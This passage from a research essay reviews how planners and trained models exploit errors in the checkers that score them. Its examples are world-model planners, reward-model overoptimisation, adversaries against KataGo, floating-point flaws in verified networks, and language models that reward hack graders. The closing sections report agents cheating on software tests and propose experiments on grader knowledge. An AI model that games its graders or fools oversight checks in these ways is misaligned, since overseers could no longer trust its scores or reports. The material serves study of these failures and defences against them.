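In theory, extra search can improve a plan, stop helping or do harm, depending on the distribution of the checker's errors. Tian, Wen and Li tested what happens in practice, using learned world models that other groups had released. In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, they carried out the planner's current plan after each round of search and compared the outcome with the model's prediction.

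### The cross-entropy method

Their main planner uses the cross-entropy method, the search in rounds described earlier. It starts with an image of the present situation and an image of the goal, and the world model's encoder turns each into a set of numerical features. A plan consists of 25 actions in five blocks of five, and the world model predicts the features after each block. The planner scores each plan by the distance between its predicted final features and those of the goal image. In each of 30 iterations, it draws 300 plans from a bell-shaped distribution, keeps the 30 with the smallest distances, and resets the distribution's mean and spread to match those of the 30. It then carries out the mean of the final distribution.

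The planner scores 9,000 sequences in all, and this search is much stronger than choosing the best of 9,000 random ones because each iteration selects the best tenth of a distribution that earlier iterations have already shifted. If refitting reproduced the best tenth exactly, ten iterations would reach sequences that random sampling would produce once in ten billion attempts. This figure is only a rough guide, since a bell curve doesn't reproduce the best tenth exactly.

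### Success falls while the predicted cost improves

Tian and colleagues tested DINO-WM, a world model that predicts the features of future camera frames, on 148 problems from the Wall task, in which an agent must get from one room to another through a door. As mentioned earlier, success fell from 56% after 11 iterations to 39% after 30. With a budget of 60 iterations, it was 28%. The predicted cost kept falling, but the true cost, which applies the same formula to the frame the agent reached, rose after the 11th iteration.

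With another world model, LeWM, success fell much less. It fell from a peak of 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube to a target, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another task with a door.

Tian and colleagues compared planners by calculating, among the problems that a planner solves after at least one iteration, the share that its final plan fails. They applied this test to thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner. Some used MPPI, a planner that averages its candidate plans and gives more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

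| Task | World model | Planner | Solved problems that the final plan failed | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall | DINO-WM | MPPI | 75 of 111 | 68% |
| Wall | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 64 of 122 | 52% |
| Reacher | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 64 of 137 | 47% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | MPPI | 35 of 110 | 32% |
| Cube | LeWM | MPPI | 25 of 151 | 17% |
| Cube | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 25 of 152 | 16% |
| Wall | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 15 of 104 | 14% |
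| PushT | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 15 of 178 | 8% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | Cross-entropy | 12 of 165 | 7% |
| TwoRoom | LeWM | MPPI | 13 of 185 | 7% |
| PushT | JEPA-WM | Cross-entropy | 3 of 48 | 6% |
| PushT | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0 of 46 | 0% |
| PointMaze | DINO-WM | Cross-entropy | 0 of 50 | 0% |

Seven combinations lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved, and the other six lost at most 8%. The boundary between the groups is uncertain, because the two combinations closest to it lost 15 of 104 and 15 of 178 solved problems, a difference that chance could explain. However, the ten combinations that Tian and colleagues also tested on separate problems fell into the same two groups. The cross-entropy planner lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block, so the damage depends heavily on the model and task.

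The share lost overstates the harm from searching too long, because it also counts plans that fluctuate between success and failure. On Wall, the cross-entropy planner solved 122 problems at some point but never more than about 83 at the same iteration. Stopping every search at the best single iteration would still have lost about 39 of the 122, compared with 64 at the end. On Cube, 25 problems solved earlier were unsolved at the end, but the total solved was only about nine below its peak. Model error still contributes to these losses. In all 61 cases on Wall and 21 on Cube where Tian and colleagues could compare a failing final plan with an earlier successful one, the failing plan had the lower predicted cost.

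### Scores that do not reveal the failures

Tian and colleagues tested whether several scores could identify failing plans, which an operator could then reject. They measured how often each score ranked a failing plan as more suspicious than a successful one; guessing would give 0.5. The predicted cost reached 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube. The distance from the predicted final state to the nearest training example did no better than guessing. The best of several other novelty scores reached 0.56 on Wall and 0.63 on Cube.

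These scores fail because the planner's search selects plans whose predicted ending resembles the goal, so the prediction looks normal whether or not it is correct. On Wall, all but one of the failing plans had a predicted ending as close to the training data as a real frame is.

The actions were slightly more informative on Wall, where some failing plans used actions larger than any in the training data. Clipping every action to the training range lowered the share lost from 52% to 37% and raised final success from 39% to 52%. On Cube, only 3% of actions lay outside the range, and clipping left the share lost at 16%. The failing plans there combined ordinary actions into sequences whose outcomes the model predicted wrongly.

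### A labelling error in the training data

Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to the training data. In the recorded images, the agent moves two units for each unit of action, but in the stored position labels it moves only one. The model learned both rates and therefore underestimates by half how far an action moves the agent. Its validation loss, the prediction error on held-out data, was normal. The failing plans used actions that were too large, but the model predicted that these plans would end in the right place.

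When Tian and colleagues fine-tuned the model on corrected positions, success rose from 39% to 82% and the share lost dropped from 52% to 5%. The same amount of fine-tuning on the original labels produced only 42% success on a smaller set of 50 problems, so the improvement came from the correction rather than the extra training.

They also measured how much of the predicted difference in cost between plans was real, by executing 50 candidates from an iteration and comparing their predicted and true costs. At iteration 10, on average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates carried over to their true costs. At iteration 20, only 44% did, and the rest was model error.

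### Reading the actions back from the prediction

Their fix, the round-trip check, adds a second, small network that works in the opposite direction from the world model. It takes two consecutive states and infers what the agent did between them. If a plan calls for a large movement but the predicted states imply a small one, the planner penalizes the plan.

The network infers only the sum of the five actions in a block, because many action sequences lead from one state to the same next state. On TwoRoom, it explained 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network inferring the individual actions did no better than guessing their average.

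Let ĉ be the predicted cost, r the mismatch and λ the weight of the penalty. The planner then ranks a working plan above a failing one if

$$\lambda\,\bigl(r_{\text{failing}} - r_{\text{working}}\bigr) \;>\; \hat c_{\text{working}} - \hat c_{\text{failing}}.$$

The penalty only has to be larger for failing plans than for working plans for the same problem, by enough to outweigh the model's mistaken ranking.

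With the check, final success rose from 39% to 76% on Wall and from 64% to 79% on Cube, and planning time increased by at most 3.1%. MPPI with JEPA-WM improved from 56% to 94%. Stopping the search early on Wall gave only 56% success. Penalizing disagreement among five versions of the predictor gave 61%, perhaps because models trained on the same faulty labels share the resulting error.

The repair has limits:

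- It assumes that the actions in a block add up to the total movement. On Reacher, where torques act on the joints of an arm, success rose only from 37% to 41%.
- It brought no significant gain for the planners that had rarely lost solved problems, and success for one of them fell from 67% to 52%.
- The benefit largely disappears on Wall if the agent can make a new plan after the first one ends. The released protocol stops each search after ten iterations, before the decline, and success after the second plan was 88% without the check and 89% with it. On Cube, where replanning did not compensate in this way, the check still raised success from 70% to 81%.
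- It does not remove the effect of search. With 60 iterations on Wall, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. The second network is also a learned model with errors of its own, and a planner that minimizes the penalty may select for those too.

Better average prediction did not reduce the share of solved problems lost either. An adjustment to LeWM on TwoRoom cut its validation loss from 0.066 to 0.012, but the share of solved problems lost rose from 7% to 10%. That rise is small enough to be chance, but the result does not support the idea that a low average error makes a model safe to search against.

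### The four effects on Wall and Cube

The planner exploited the labelling error without representing it, so none of these failures is adversarial Goodhart, although Tian and colleagues call the failing plans adversarial.

On Wall, the main effect is extremal Goodhart. The position error grows in proportion to the size of the action, so it matters little for small movements but becomes decisive when the search moves towards large ones. Some of these large actions lie outside the training data, but clipping them reduced the share lost by less than a third, so keeping each action within the training range was not enough.

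Regressional Goodhart probably also contributes. As the search converges, the remaining candidates become more alike in true cost, so errors of constant size account for more of the differences in their estimated cost. This could explain some of the fall from 85% to 44%. But independent, normally distributed noise would only slow the improvement, and on Wall the results got worse. Correcting the labels removed nearly all of the losses there, which suggests that the systematic error caused most of them. Tian and colleagues did not trace the cause on the other tasks.

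Causal Goodhart plays no part, because the plans cannot alter the camera or the encoder that supplies the measurement.

### When more search helps

Many planners fail because they search too little. *IMWM* (2026) replaced a learned predictor with the true dynamics and left the rest of the planner unchanged. Success barely improved, and on one task it fell, so a limited search can fail even when every prediction is right. *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) found that wider search raised success with the scoring rule unchanged. In one comparison, a single long search solved 70 of 144 PushT episodes, while the same total amount of search spread over several replans solved 52.

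The useful amount of search varies widely. In *How Much Planning Is Enough?* (2026), eight iterations of the cross-entropy method did as well as 30 on PushT, with 96% success. The paper's method selected budgets from 3.3% to 80% of the full search, depending on the model and task. In a single scene from *When More Planning Hurts* (2026), a plan with a predicted cost of 19.7 succeeded, but after further updates lowered the predicted cost to 10.3, the task failed. The paper lists several possible causes besides prediction error, including later decisions by the controller.

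*Search or Scoring?* tests whether a planner failed because it searched too little or because the world model's predictions were wrong. It compares the planner's choice with a known solution. If the model rates the known solution above every candidate the planner tried, the search missed it. If the model rates a failing candidate at least as highly, its scores are at fault. On PushT, most failures came from search, and quadrupling the number of candidates per iteration helped. With DINO-WM, successes there rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks, the scores were at fault. The larger search found plans that the model rated better on 108 of 112 tasks, but successes went from 45 to 43. With a second world model, successes rose from 27 to 34, which may be chance.

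The cost formula itself worked well on Metaworld. When applied to the real outcome of each plan, it separated successes from failures with a score of 0.94, where guessing again scores 0.5. When applied to the predicted outcomes, it scored 0.54.

A further experiment isolated the effect of model error by lowering only the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor, keeping the PushT tasks and the planner fixed. Wrong scores accounted for 22% of the failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits, and all of them at 3 bits.

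*Search or Scoring?* also includes a test close to blind search, in which the model chose among 30 action sequences taken from recorded demonstrations and had no influence on which ones were available. On Metaworld, 95% of tasks had at least one working sequence among the 30. DINO-WM's choice worked on 50% of tasks, versus 45% for a random choice. On the tasks where the model ranked the sequences worst, success fell from 42% to 32% as the number of candidates grew. Because these tasks were grouped by how well the model ranked their outcomes, the drop illustrates how blind search can do harm but does not show how common the harm is.

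On Wall, *Search or Scoring?* attributes most failures to search, because in 19 of 25 failures the model scored a scripted route through the door better than the planner's best candidate. This seems to contradict Tian and colleagues, but both findings can be true if the model scores the scripted route best, the failing final plan second and an earlier, clumsier success third. The search then replaces the clumsy success with the failing plan and never finds the scripted route, so it makes the plan worse even though a better search would solve the problem.

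Planners that follow gradients show a similar divergence. In *CriticJEPA*, the model underestimated the cost by 8.6 at the start of such a search and by 16.7 at the end.

### An early case in a learned video game

In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a controller entirely inside a learned model of a scene from the game Doom, in which the player must dodge fireballs. The model was trained on data from random play. One network compressed each frame, and another predicted the next compressed frame and whether the player would die. An evolutionary algorithm adjusted the controller, a linear function with only 1,088 parameters, to maximize survival time in the learned model.

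The temperature setting controls how random the model's predictions are. Scores are average survival times in steps, with a maximum of 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

| Temperature | Score in the learned model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

At the two lowest temperatures, the controllers scored close to the maximum in the model, but in the game they did slightly worse than a player that moves at random, which survives for 210 steps.

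In Ha and Schmidhuber's early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that kept the simulated monsters from firing, or made fireballs disappear as they formed. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) retells this as an agent exploiting a flaw in its world model. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a controller usually visits states far from the training data, so this is an example of extremal Goodhart.

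The score at temperature 0.1 has a different cause. In that version, the monsters never fire, whatever the player does, because the model cannot switch to predicting that they fire. Every controller does well, so the search has nothing to exploit. A gate that used this model would pass any plan, even one produced without any search.

The controller received the predicting network's internal state as one of its inputs. Ha and Schmidhuber note that this made it easier for the controller to find ways of manipulating the simulation. This doesn't imply that the controller represented where the simulation was wrong, since training rewarded only survival in the model.

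Randomness made the flaws harder to exploit, but too much made the simulated game too difficult to learn from. Finding the best temperature also required scores from the real game, which an operator may not be able to obtain safely. Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), a longer version of the paper, proposes repeatedly running the controller in the real environment and retraining the model on the new data.

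### Fitted curves for reward models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the effect of search strength more precisely in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They studied reward models, networks that predict which of two answers people will prefer. Because human judgments are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller proxy models on these labels, then optimized a language model's answers against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

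They measured search strength by d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original language model. For best-of-n selection and for reinforcement learning (RL), the gain in gold score followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha-\beta \ln d).$$

The constants α and β differ between the two methods, but both curves rise and then fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks where the derivative α − 2βd is zero, at d = α/(2β). It returns to zero at twice that distance, where the divergence is four times as large. If the gain peaked at about 150 candidates, for example, it would be gone at about 24 million. For RL, the gain returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data on up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

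They interpret the curves using the four Goodhart effects. Normally distributed noise would reduce the initial slope of the gold score relative to the proxy score, but never make the gold score's curve turn down. They therefore attribute the difference in slope to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. In their view, causal Goodhart looks much the same as regressional Goodhart.

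This interpretation is inferred from the shape of the curves. The researchers acknowledge that noise with a different distribution might also cause the decline, and heavy-tailed noise can do so. Larger proxy models had a smaller β, which fits the idea that they stay accurate over a wider range of answers.

The formula also gives an estimate of how much retraining the proxy would help. If developers divide the distance d into k equal stages and train a new proxy before each, and if α and β stay the same, the total gain is

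$$k\cdot\frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha-\beta\ln\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha-\beta\ln d)+\beta d\ln k.$$

Retraining therefore adds βd ln k to the gold score. It reduces the decline that Gao and colleagues attribute to extremal Goodhart, but it doesn't change α, so the loss due to noise stays the same.

Gao and colleagues also compared language models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. The gold scores of both peaked at almost the same divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same, so the larger model did not seem to exploit the proxy sooner. A comparison of only two sizes is weak evidence about much more capable systems. They did not expect their results to include adversarial Goodhart, because they considered the models too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold once models can do so.

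### Later findings on size and accuracy

Later results on the size of the optimizing system are mixed. According to *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026), more capable agents often reach a higher proxy reward and a lower true reward than weaker ones. It also cites a case in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. Both were trained by direct alignment, which uses preferences without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that quality also rises and then falls under direct alignment.

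Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing models of four sizes against language-model judges. "Thinking" judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, while "answer-only" judges gave the verdict directly. A larger judge, trained on readers' votes, provided the reference ratings.

Against a thinking judge, the largest writer, with 8 billion parameters, peaked at about step 130 of 460. The 4-billion writer peaked at about step 320, and the two smaller ones near the end. Gao and colleagues had expected larger models to peak earlier but did not find this. The largest writer still reached the highest peak, and against an answer-only judge, larger writers simply did better. Raychev and colleagues caution that the curves do not identify the mechanism.

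A judge's accuracy on a fixed test set did not predict how useful it was for training. Thinking judges were more accurate at every size, but answer-only judges produced the higher-rated writer in seven of eight matched comparisons. One thinking judge trained a better writer at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause of the difference. In a small follow-up, a different reference judge preferred the answer-only results in 42 of 80 comparisons, which is close to chance.

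### When the model is only a gate

All of these planners optimize the score of the same model that evaluates their plans. A gated planner optimizes a separate objective, such as speed, and its plan only has to pass the model's check. This difference is the main obstacle to applying these results to gated planners.

When a planner minimizes predicted cost, every further error in a plan's favour makes the planner more likely to choose that plan. A gate only checks whether a plan's score passes a threshold, so an error that raises the score far above the threshold has no more effect than one that just gets the plan through. The losses of 14% to 68% therefore do not estimate how often a gate would accept a bad plan. They also count plans that miss a goal, and a model may predict safety-relevant quantities better or worse than it predicts arrival at a target.

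A gated planner's objective can still move its plans away from the data on which the checking model is accurate, as in the robot brake example. These experiments do not measure that effect. A direct test would use the world model as a gate, have the planner rank the passing plans by travel time, and count the falsely accepted plans as the search gets longer.

The detection results apply more directly if the planner can optimize against a copy of the checking model before it submits a plan. After such a search on Wall, predicted cost barely separated failing plans from successful ones, so a threshold on it would have accepted both at similar rates. A checking model with different errors would reject some of the failing plans, but the number depends on whether its developers trained it on the same faulty data.

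## Experiments: searchers with access to the checker's inner workings

The cross-entropy method uses only the scores that a world model assigns to plans. A planner with access to the internals can also use the model's gradients to adjust every number in a plan at once.

For example, suppose a route for the delivery robot consists of 100 numbers, and the simulator makes a tiny error on each. Nudging a number one way adds 1 centimetre to the predicted clearance and nudging it the other way subtracts 1 centimetre, but the real clearance stays the same. If a planner nudges all 100 numbers at random, most of these errors cancel, and the best of 9,000 attempts gains about 38 centimetres of false clearance. A single step along the gradient nudges every number in the direction that raises the predicted clearance, and gains 1 metre. Random nudging would need about 10³⁰ attempts to match it.

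### Planning by gradient

*Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues, 2025) studied such planners with DINO-WM, one of the world models on which Tian and colleagues tested the cross-entropy method. The planner starts with a random sequence of actions. The world model predicts the final state, and the planner uses the gradient to adjust all the actions so that this state moves closer to the goal. It repeats this 100 times, whereas the cross-entropy method scores 9,000 sequences.

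They measured exploitation as each plan's real cost minus its predicted cost. On 50 problems from PointMaze, in which a ball must reach a target in a maze, gradient planning lowered the predicted cost but not the real one, so the gap grew during the search. The cross-entropy method produced almost no gap, even though it examined far more plans. That result may be specific to PointMaze, since Tian and colleagues also found no losses there but heavy losses on Wall.

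Agrawal and colleagues suggest two reasons for the gap. Gradient steps can move a plan into states that the training data never covered, where the model's errors are large and compound from one predicted step to the next. The model is also trained only to predict the next state, which doesn't keep its gradients well behaved, so the predicted cost can have many false minima.

The slope of the predicted cost is the sum of the slope of the real cost and the slope of the model's error. The planner follows this sum and does not represent its two parts separately. The researchers could separate them only because they also ran the plans in a simulator.

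### Retraining the model

They tried two remedies. In the first, online world modeling, they ran the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and trained the model on the results. Ha and Schmidhuber had proposed something similar for their learned version of Doom. The second, adversarial world modeling, needs no simulator. For each recorded step, it estimates which small change to the state and action would most increase the model's prediction error, and trains the model to predict the recorded outcome despite that change.

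The table gives success rates on 50 problems per task, with replanning after every action. The researchers did not test online world modeling on Reacher.

| Task | Gradient planning, original model | Gradient planning, online world modeling | Gradient planning, adversarial world modeling | Cross-entropy method, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| PointMaze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
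| Wall | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reacher | 42% | – | 76% | 66% |

In two further tasks, a robot arm pushed a rope or a pile of particles into a target shape, and a score out of 100 measured how close it came. Adversarial world modeling raised the gradient planner's score from 18 to 39 on the rope and from 74 to 79 on the particles. The cross-entropy method scored 39 on the rope and 80 on the particles.

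Each problem counts for 2 percentage points, so the gap between 98% and 92% on PointMaze is three problems and could easily be chance. There is stronger evidence that, with adversarial world modeling, gradient planning performed about as well as the cross-entropy method in about a tenth of the time.

The failure of online world modeling is more surprising, because it trains the model on the plans that exploited it. Less retraining might explain the result on PushT, but on Wall both methods used 1,920 trajectories, although the adversarial method went through them twice. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that gaps in the data are not necessarily the cause of the exploitation. They favor an explanation based on the shape of the predicted cost, which the adversarial method smoothed and the online method left almost unchanged. But some of the original failures must have had another cause, because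 on PointMaze online world modeling raised success by 20 points without reducing the gap between predicted and real cost.

Smoothing makes a model's errors harder to reach by following gradients, but the errors may remain. It also trains the model to predict the same outcome for slightly different actions, even though those actions lead to slightly different outcomes in reality. It made planning worse when the changes to the state were large.

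Access to gradients can also help a planner find plans that really work. In a task based on recordings of human movement, each action consists of 48 numbers describing changes in body position and joint angles. For the longest plans, the cross-entropy method ended further from the target pose than gradient planning did, even with the original model.

### Adversaries trained against a Go program

Some searches target the mistakes of one particular system. In an early example with a very strong target, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022) trained programs, called adversaries, to defeat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a tree search uses these estimates to look ahead.

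The adversaries could run KataGo's network on any position, but they had no access to its weights or gradients. They learned only from games against fixed copies of KataGo, and when looking ahead they used KataGo's network to predict its replies.

The first adversary used 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game. When the researchers added a rule that prevented this, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

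They then trained a second adversary against the protected version, using 14% of KataGo's compute. It learned to exploit KataGo's tendency to misjudge large groups of its own stones that form a ring. It won 97.3% of games against the original KataGo with 4,096 search steps per move, which is already well above human level. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games with ten million steps per move.

Both adversaries lose to human amateurs. This is an important control, because a program could also beat KataGo simply by playing better Go.

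Self-play should remove weaknesses that are easy to find, since a program that discovers one learns to avoid it. KataGo's self-play used seven times as much compute as the second adversary's training but did not find the problem with rings. As far as Wang and colleagues know, the many people who had played with the program since 2019 did not find it either. In a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the adversary captured the ring.

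### Search and information in the Go experiments

Some of the Go results help to separate the effect of the adversary's search from the effect of its information about KataGo. Giving the second adversary more than 600 search steps per move did not help it and may have made it worse, but better predictions of KataGo's replies made a large difference in one test. Against KataGo with eight search steps, the first adversary won 15% of games when it predicted KataGo's replies as though KataGo did no search, and 88% when it simulated KataGo's search too.

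This comparison doesn't hold effort constant, because simulating the opponent's search multiplies the computation needed for each prediction. The second adversary gained nothing from the simulation in tests where KataGo used up to 128 search steps. The extra information was also about KataGo's replies rather than its errors.

A human player's results are clearer evidence that knowledge can replace search. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won over 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without help from a computer. The search that found KataGo's error took place during the adversary's training, so the expert could learn the error from those games and exploit it with ordinary human look-ahead. Without further training, the adversary itself did poorly against other programs, winning 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

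The adversaries meet the basic definition of adversarial Goodhart because their goal was opposed to KataGo's and they had information about how it evaluates positions. It is less clear whether they represented the weakness as a weakness. Training rewarded them for winning, so their networks may simply have learned which moves work.

### Later defences

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began including ring positions in its training. Without further training of its own, the second adversary won steadily less often, and it lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version using 32 search steps. After more training against the improved versions, it won 47% of games against the same version using 4,096 steps. Its information about KataGo's errors had become outdated as the developers corrected them, and the further training updated it.

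Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences, each against adversaries trained to beat the defended program.

| Defence | Search steps per move for the defended program | Games won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (version of December 2023) | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions (version of May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
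| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different network design, the vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The adversary that won 91% of its games had 6% of its opponent's training compute and used a weakness unrelated to rings. In the nine-round defence, the program learned to beat all the adversaries from earlier rounds. The adversary that then won 81% of games had less than 5% of the defended program's compute and used another kind of ring. People find the different kinds of ring about equally easy to handle, but the program's training did not carry over from one kind to another.

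The defences did increase the compute needed for attacks, and giving the defending program more search also helped. Against the nine-round defence, the adversary that won 81% of games when the defender used 512 search steps won only 4% when it used 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed adversary took little compute, and they think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program robust.

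For a gate, this suggests that correcting known errors stops a planner that reuses old plans, but not one that can train against the corrected checker. All of these adversaries could query the defended program freely. An operator could prevent this by keeping the checker private and limiting submissions.

### Proofs about the wrong computation

KataGo's evaluation of a position is only an estimate, but some image classifiers come with mathematical proofs, which act as a gate much like the one Dalrymple and colleagues describe. A classifier is robust at a given image if every image within a certain distance receives the same label. A verifier tries to prove this from a mathematical description of the network, and certifies the image if it succeeds. Most verifiers assume that the network computes with real numbers. Computers round to floating-point numbers, which have limited precision, so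 the proof applies to a slightly different computation from the one the computer performs.

Jia and Rinard (2020) showed in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that this difference can invalidate certificates. They tested two small classifiers with the verifier MIPVerify, which itself ran in floating point. They ran the classifiers in five common ways. In 82 of 320 cases, they found an image that the verifier had certified and a nearby image that the running network labelled differently. They succeeded at least once with each way of running the network.

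The researchers deliberately searched near the limit of what the verifier would certify, so the 26% success rate does not estimate how often certificates are false. They knew about the verifier's error, while their search program only tried small random changes and kept those that helped. CROWN, a more conservative verifier, certified 29 of the 32 ordinary images of handwritten digits but none of the borderline ones. CROWN also failed when Jia and Rinard designed the network themselves.

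Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, designed networks whose behaviour depends on details of the computer, such as its numerical precision or the order in which it adds numbers. One network classified 98.11% of test images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. They tested ten configurations of eight verifiers on four types of hidden behaviour, and every configuration missed two of the types. One of those two never became active in the eight computing environments they tried, so a user might never encounter it. The designers knew what the verifiers' proofs left out and built the networks around it, so they did not have to search for a failure.

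### The same search with and without an informed designer

Murray's *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) comes closest to holding search fixed while varying knowledge. It studies a formally verified certifier that uses exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors, although the network it certifies still does. Murray ran the same type of search for false certificates on ordinary test images, first with normally trained networks and then with networks he had altered to amplify rounding errors.

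| Images | False certificates found, original network | False certificates found, altered network |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0 | 24 (0.25% of certified images) |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 0 | 204 (2.5%) |
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 0 | 370 (7.9%) |

The alterations cut accuracy by less than two percentage points and left the certificates almost unchanged, so a user would not have noticed the problem from either. The search can miss failures, so all the counts are minimums. A separate search did find false certificates for the original networks, but only at distances up to about two millionths, whereas the certificates normally cover distances of 0.141 to 0.3.

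In this experiment, the human designer knew about the error, but the search program had no representation of it. The designer used that knowledge to enlarge an error, whereas an error-aware planner, as defined earlier, chooses plans where an error already exists. The result therefore applies most directly to a system that writes a controller or program for someone else to verify. Such a system could make a harmless inaccuracy in the verifier dangerous.

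Murray also developed a certifier to remedy this. It calculates an upper bound on how far rounding could move the network's output, and certifies an image only if an error that large would not change the label. In practice, it rejected every certificate that he had shown to be false, and certified no images on the altered networks at the standard distances.

With this guarantee, the share of test images that were both certified and correctly classified fell from 95.4% to 95.2% for handwritten digits, from 79.5% to 78.5% for clothing, and from 36.0% to 17.0% for everyday objects. Measuring the network's rounding errors before deployment raised the last figure to 27.5%. The guarantee assumes standard rounding rules, which some specialized hardware does not follow.

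### What a language model knows about its grader

With language models, researchers can vary knowledge more directly by telling a model how its grader works. Experiments from 2026 have varied related factors.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) uses training to give a model a belief about its graders, without mentioning them in the prompt. In one case, the model is trained to believe that automatic graders prefer double quotation marks while OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones, and is then tested to see which preference it follows. To check whether models accepted the planted belief, the researchers screened about 26,000 responses from models trained to exploit their graders. Automatic screening narrowed these to 19, and manual review found one in which the model considered that the information might be misleading.

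This design can show whether a model optimizes for its grader's approval. The model represents what the grader rewards, which is different from representing where the grader passes wrong answers.

*Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) varies how far the prompt approves of reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the intended task. In the neutral condition, the prompt describes ways of doing this as behaviour that language models have shown in training. Other conditions add that such behaviour is helpful, that passing the grading script is the only goal, that the behaviour is undesirable, or that only dangerously misaligned AI systems would engage in it. The prompt's author supplies the knowledge of how to reward hack, and the conditions differ mainly in whether the model has permission to use it.

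*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) studies models that gain knowledge through experience. It plants exploits in text-based games and lets models play several games in a row while remembering the earlier ones. The experiment ran three models 20 times each and left out two others that had shown no hacking in this setting. The three often needed several games to discover an exploit, but a model that had used one almost always did so again. This fits the idea that exploits are hard to find but easy to reuse. However, models that are more willing to cheat would also use a first exploit and then later ones, so the pattern does not isolate the effect of knowledge.

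In the language-model experiment in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), the researchers know the grader's error exactly. The model is asked to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the grader checks only the last pair. Of the 4,096 possible answers, 1,024 pass and only one is correct. The model receives the same reward for any answer that passes, whether or not it is correct. A random answer has a one-in-four chance of passing, so even an uninformed model would find the error almost immediately.

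None of these manipulations varies search and knowledge of the grader's errors independently. A better experiment would use a much rarer error, for example one that a random answer hits once in a thousand attempts, and a separate record of which answers are correct. The researchers would allow 1, 10 or 1,000 submissions, and at each limit give the model one of four descriptions of the grader:

- no description
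- an accurate general description that doesn't mention the error
- the exact location of the error
- an equally detailed description of an error that does not exist

The false description controls for the possibility that any mention of a flaw encourages cheating. Each condition should also include the same statement about whether exploiting the grader is acceptable.

A model that hits the error only by chance would do so in 0.1% of trials with one submission, 1% with ten and 63% with a thousand. A model that can locate the error and tries to exploit it would succeed with its first submission. If the informed model performs no better than the uninformed one, it may have refused to exploit the error, or it may have treated the description as false or misinterpreted it. The researchers would also have to limit how long the model reasons before each submission, because it could otherwise test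 many candidates without submitting them.

Moving the error halfway through, without telling the model, would be another test. As with the robot's glass doors and hedges, only a model that relies on the description would keep aiming at the old location.

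## Observation: agents and verified systems in use

Outside controlled experiments, nobody sets how hard an AI agent searches or how much it knows about its checker. But many current agents reason in text before they act, so investigators can read that reasoning. In 2026, investigators examined the reasoning of agents that had tried to get past automated scorers.

These scorers are gates, not world models, because they pass or fail finished work instead of predicting what a plan will do. The evidence from them is therefore about agents' knowledge and goals when they face a gate, not about errors in predicting consequences.

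### How often a model exploits its tests

METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks of different lengths to estimate its time horizon. This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. The model sometimes exploited bugs in the test environment or used methods that the task had ruled out. METR calls both cheating, and its estimate depends heavily on how it counts the attempts that involved cheating.

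| How METR counts detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
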